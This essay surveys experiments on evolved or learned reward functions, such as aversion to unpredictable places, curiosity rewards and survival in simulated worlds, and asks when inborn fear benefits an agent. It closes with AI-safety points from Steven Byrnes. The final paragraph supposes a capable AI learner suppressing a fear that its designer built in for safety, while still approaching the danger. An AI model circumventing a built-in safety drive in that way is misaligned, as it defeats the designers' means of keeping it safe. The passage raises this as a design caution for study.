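In their other experiment, Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions on an agent in a room with two boxes. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalised hunger less beside a half-open box (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). The agents therefore practised opening the empty boxes, and already knew how to open them when food appeared.

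These negative numbers made the agent's starting values optimistic, like the constants that other designers subtract from rewards, so they aren't a kind of fear. Only attraction emerged in the boxes and worm experiments, and nothing in either world could hurt the agent. Barto, Singh and Lewis write in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that "appropriately cautious exploration" helps animals reproduce, but the experiment they describe there is the one with the boxes, where caution has no use.

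An aversion did emerge when Sorg and colleagues gave the agent something it couldn't model accurately. One of their worlds has a dark room in the middle, made up of two squares the agent can't tell apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept walking in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The researchers searched for the best reward weights for eating, novelty and the recent error of the agent's model, which they averaged so that ordinary randomness would mostly cancel out.

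The best weights were 0.267 for eating, 0.047 for novelty and −0.963 for model error. Agents with this reward avoided the dark room and ate about 895 worms per 10,000 steps, compared with 138 for agents rewarded only for eating. The search found nearly the same weights in a second world, where a giant fan blew the agent back in a way its model couldn't represent.

The weight on novelty was positive, so the agents were drawn to new things and avoided only those they kept failing to predict, which isn't neophobia. The error estimate for an untried action starts at zero, so the penalty appears only after the agent has tried it. The dark room only wasted the agent's time, but the penalty would come too late if the first try were fatal.

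Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, search over much richer rewards, which a neural network computes from the agent's whole history. Each new agent starts with a random policy and learns only from these rewards. The researchers adjust the network to increase the task reward that agents collect over their whole lives. In a world with a hidden goal, the network learned to reward visits to new places only until the agent found the goal.

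In another world, the agent could go to one of three objects in each episode. Their rewards were fixed for life but varied between lives:

| Object | Range of rewards | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 to 1 | Trying it early, then returning only if it was better than C |
| B | −0.5 to 0 | Staying away throughout |
| C | 0 to 0.5 | Trying it early, then returning only if it was better than A |

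B is never better than C, so an agent has no reason to touch B. A averages 0, less than C's 0.25, but an agent that tries both and keeps to the better one can eventually earn about 0.40 per episode.

The search therefore produced an inborn aversion to a constant hazard and curiosity about an uncertain one. But B's worst reward was only −0.5, and the agents were eager to try A, which could be twice as bad. Trying a bad A spoiled only one episode of an agent's life, so the experiment doesn't show what the search would have produced if an object had been lethal.

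The oldest of these experiments did include deadly things. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a world of plants, sheltering trees, walls and carnivores. Each agent inherited an action network, which chose its moves and changed with learning, and an evaluation network, which judged how good its situation was and never changed. The agent's reward was

reward = evaluation now − evaluation one step earlier

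If the evaluation falls as a carnivore gets closer, every step towards one brings a negative reward. The agent can then learn to keep its distance without first being bitten.

In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt this world because the original report had few settings and no statistics. They ran 4,000 trials of up to 2,000 steps for each kind of agent and measured how long the population lasted.

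| Agents | Average survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Adding evolution to learning lengthened survival by about 60 steps. Evolution alone did worse than random movement, perhaps because 2,000 steps give it little time to work. These figures are weak evidence about fear, since agents inherited initial action weights as well as evaluations, and survival times don't reveal what the evaluation networks came to rate as good or bad. A carnivore's attack also took only a tenth of an agent's full health, so a healthy agent could survive several bites and learn from them.

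### Which curiosity suits which world

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues compared six hand-designed curiosity rewards instead of searching for the best possible reward. They generated mazes of 100 states, with several types of room, and let each agent explore for 2,000 steps.

| Type of room | What is unusual about it | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | Novelty, surprise and information gain found new states about equally fast |
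| Sink | 50 extra one-way links lead into it | Novelty found new states fastest |
| Source | 50 extra one-way links lead out of it | Surprise and information gain gave a more accurate model than novelty |
| Random | Actions lead to a random neighbouring state | Agents seeking surprise lingered there |

Across 135 variations of these mazes, information gain was generally best for finding every state and for learning an accurate model, and novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. An equal mix of the two came close to the best result on all three measures. However, the results depended heavily on the layout. Novelty did well when the states lay in a line, but was among the worst at finding new states when the path kept branching. Agents seeking novelty sometimes continued to a place they knew was new and missed a parallel branch.

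None of these mazes contained a real danger. A sink is easy to enter and hard to leave, but an agent can learn the way out. Agents seeking information tried every action and so kept falling in, which only slowed them down. If the sink had been a trap with no way out, the first fall would have ended their exploration.

One of the six rewards, *empowerment*, made agents timid by accident. It rewards an agent for being where its actions have many different but predictable outcomes. A place where four actions reliably lead to four different states scores 2 bits. The agents initially assumed that an untried action was equally likely to lead anywhere, so unexplored places seemed to offer no control, and the agents stayed in familiar ones. They did badly on every measure, as expected in a world with no dangers to avoid. Gruaz and colleagues call this version "naive" because empowerment was meant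 for agents that already know how their world works.

### When an inborn fear pays

The searches suggest that inborn fear helps only under some conditions, which a simple calculation can identify. Suppose an animal will meet some kind of object 100 times in its life. If the object is harmless, each approach has a payoff of 1. If it is dangerous, the first approach has a payoff of −H, and an animal that survives keeps away from then on. The object is dangerous in a share s of generations.

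An animal without inborn fear gets 100(1 − s) − Hs on average. One that always stays away gets 0, so fear pays when

s > 100 / (100 + H)

If the danger is a sting that reduces the animal's reward by 5, an inborn fear helps only if the object is dangerous in more than 95 per cent of generations. If the danger is death, and the rest of the animal's life is worth 1,000, the fear helps if the object is dangerous in more than 9 per cent of generations. Animals can learn about stings for themselves without losing much, because one sting is enough to teach them.

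The danger also has to look the same from one generation to the next. If the lethal berry is always red, the benefit of fearing red berries easily outweighs the harm. But if the lethal colour is chosen at random from 20 in each generation, red is lethal in only 5 per cent of generations, and fearing it does more harm than good. A general wariness of unfamiliar berries might still help, especially if the animal can take a small sample first, as wild rats do. Neophobia may therefore have evolved in response to dangers that are common but keep changing in appearance.

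Finally, the animal has to recognise the danger before touching it, so a sign that appears only on contact, such as the taste of a poison that kills at the first bite, doesn't help. Suppose 90 per cent of dangerous objects and 10 per cent of harmless ones hiss, and the animal fears only those that hiss. If the danger is death, fear now benefits the animal whenever s is above about 1.1 per cent, because it rarely keeps the animal away from anything harmless.

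These conditions favour some kind of inborn protection, but not necessarily a fear signal in the reward. A Bayesian planner with the right prior would arrive at the same thresholds without such a signal. Evolution could also supply a reflex, and Barto notes that inborn mechanisms can trigger fixed patterns of behaviour without learning.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, agents that inherited a policy did well from the start, while those that inherited only a reward had to learn what to do. That delay could be fatal, unless the penalty begins at a safe distance from the danger. But when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, the inherited policies did badly and the inherited reward still worked. An animal whose body changes as it grows might therefore benefit from both a reflex that gets it through the first encounter and a fear that teaches it how to keep away afterwards.

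### Leaving the search to a machine

Designers can automate the search for a reward, and some now have language models write reward functions as code, test them on agents and revise the best ones. Whether such a search produces fear depends on how designers score the agents. As with meta-learning, a search that scores only the finished agent does not favor reward functions that prevent deaths during training.

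Scoring episodes separately can also make the result too cautious. When Zheng and colleagues did this, a bad first try of object A counted as a failure in the search, even though the agent could use the lesson in later episodes. Scoring whole lives gave better results in three of their four worlds.

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) describes a method that adjusts an agent's reward during its life, using the agent's own experience. This method cannot produce a fear of something that kills at the first encounter, so that fear has to come from a search over many lives or from the designer.

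Rewards for novelty have the opposite problem. According to *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), an agent rewarded for behaving in new ways may abandon behaviour that helps it survive, simply because it is no longer new.

Designers also benefit from being able to read what the search has found. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo tested a second kind of agent, with short lists of soft if-then rules in place of both networks. In principle, an evolved fear could appear there as a rule that gives a low evaluation when a carnivore is near. Populations of these agents lasted 1,277 steps on average, about 200 more than those with neural networks, so the simpler form didn't make them worse at surviving.

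### Inborn drives for brain-like AI

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that anyone who builds an AI modelled on the brain will have to decide which drives to give it. In Byrnes's account, most of the brain, including the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns during life. Genes largely determine the hypothalamus and brainstem, which steer that learning with rewards and inborn reactions. These two regions have crude detectors that might respond to something small that scuttles, without any concept of a spider. The rest of the brain learns to predict the reaction, so a person can come to feel afraid just thinking of a spider.

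A designer would have to write the steering part, and could include curiosity or fear while leaving out drives such as envy. Byrnes considers choosing drives that would make such an AI safe an unsolved problem.

One objection is that neuroscientists disagree about how much of the cortex's knowledge is learned. If the cortex starts out with substantial knowledge, some of an animal's inborn caution could be a prior in the cortex rather than a separate drive. Another objection is that AI systems needn't resemble brains. Language models are trained on human writing, much of it about what is dangerous, so they can have information about a hazard before they act.

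A third difficulty is that many harms people want an AI to avoid don't meet the conditions for inborn fear. Spiders have looked much the same for millions of years, and a crude detector can pick them out. Such a detector would have more trouble with a financial plan that will ruin someone, or with a danger that a new technology has just created.

A capable learner may also find ways to avoid the fear without avoiding the danger. People do this when they take a sedative before a flight. That is mostly harmless when the fear is exaggerated, but a designer who relies on fear to keep an agent safe would need to stop the agent from suppressing it.
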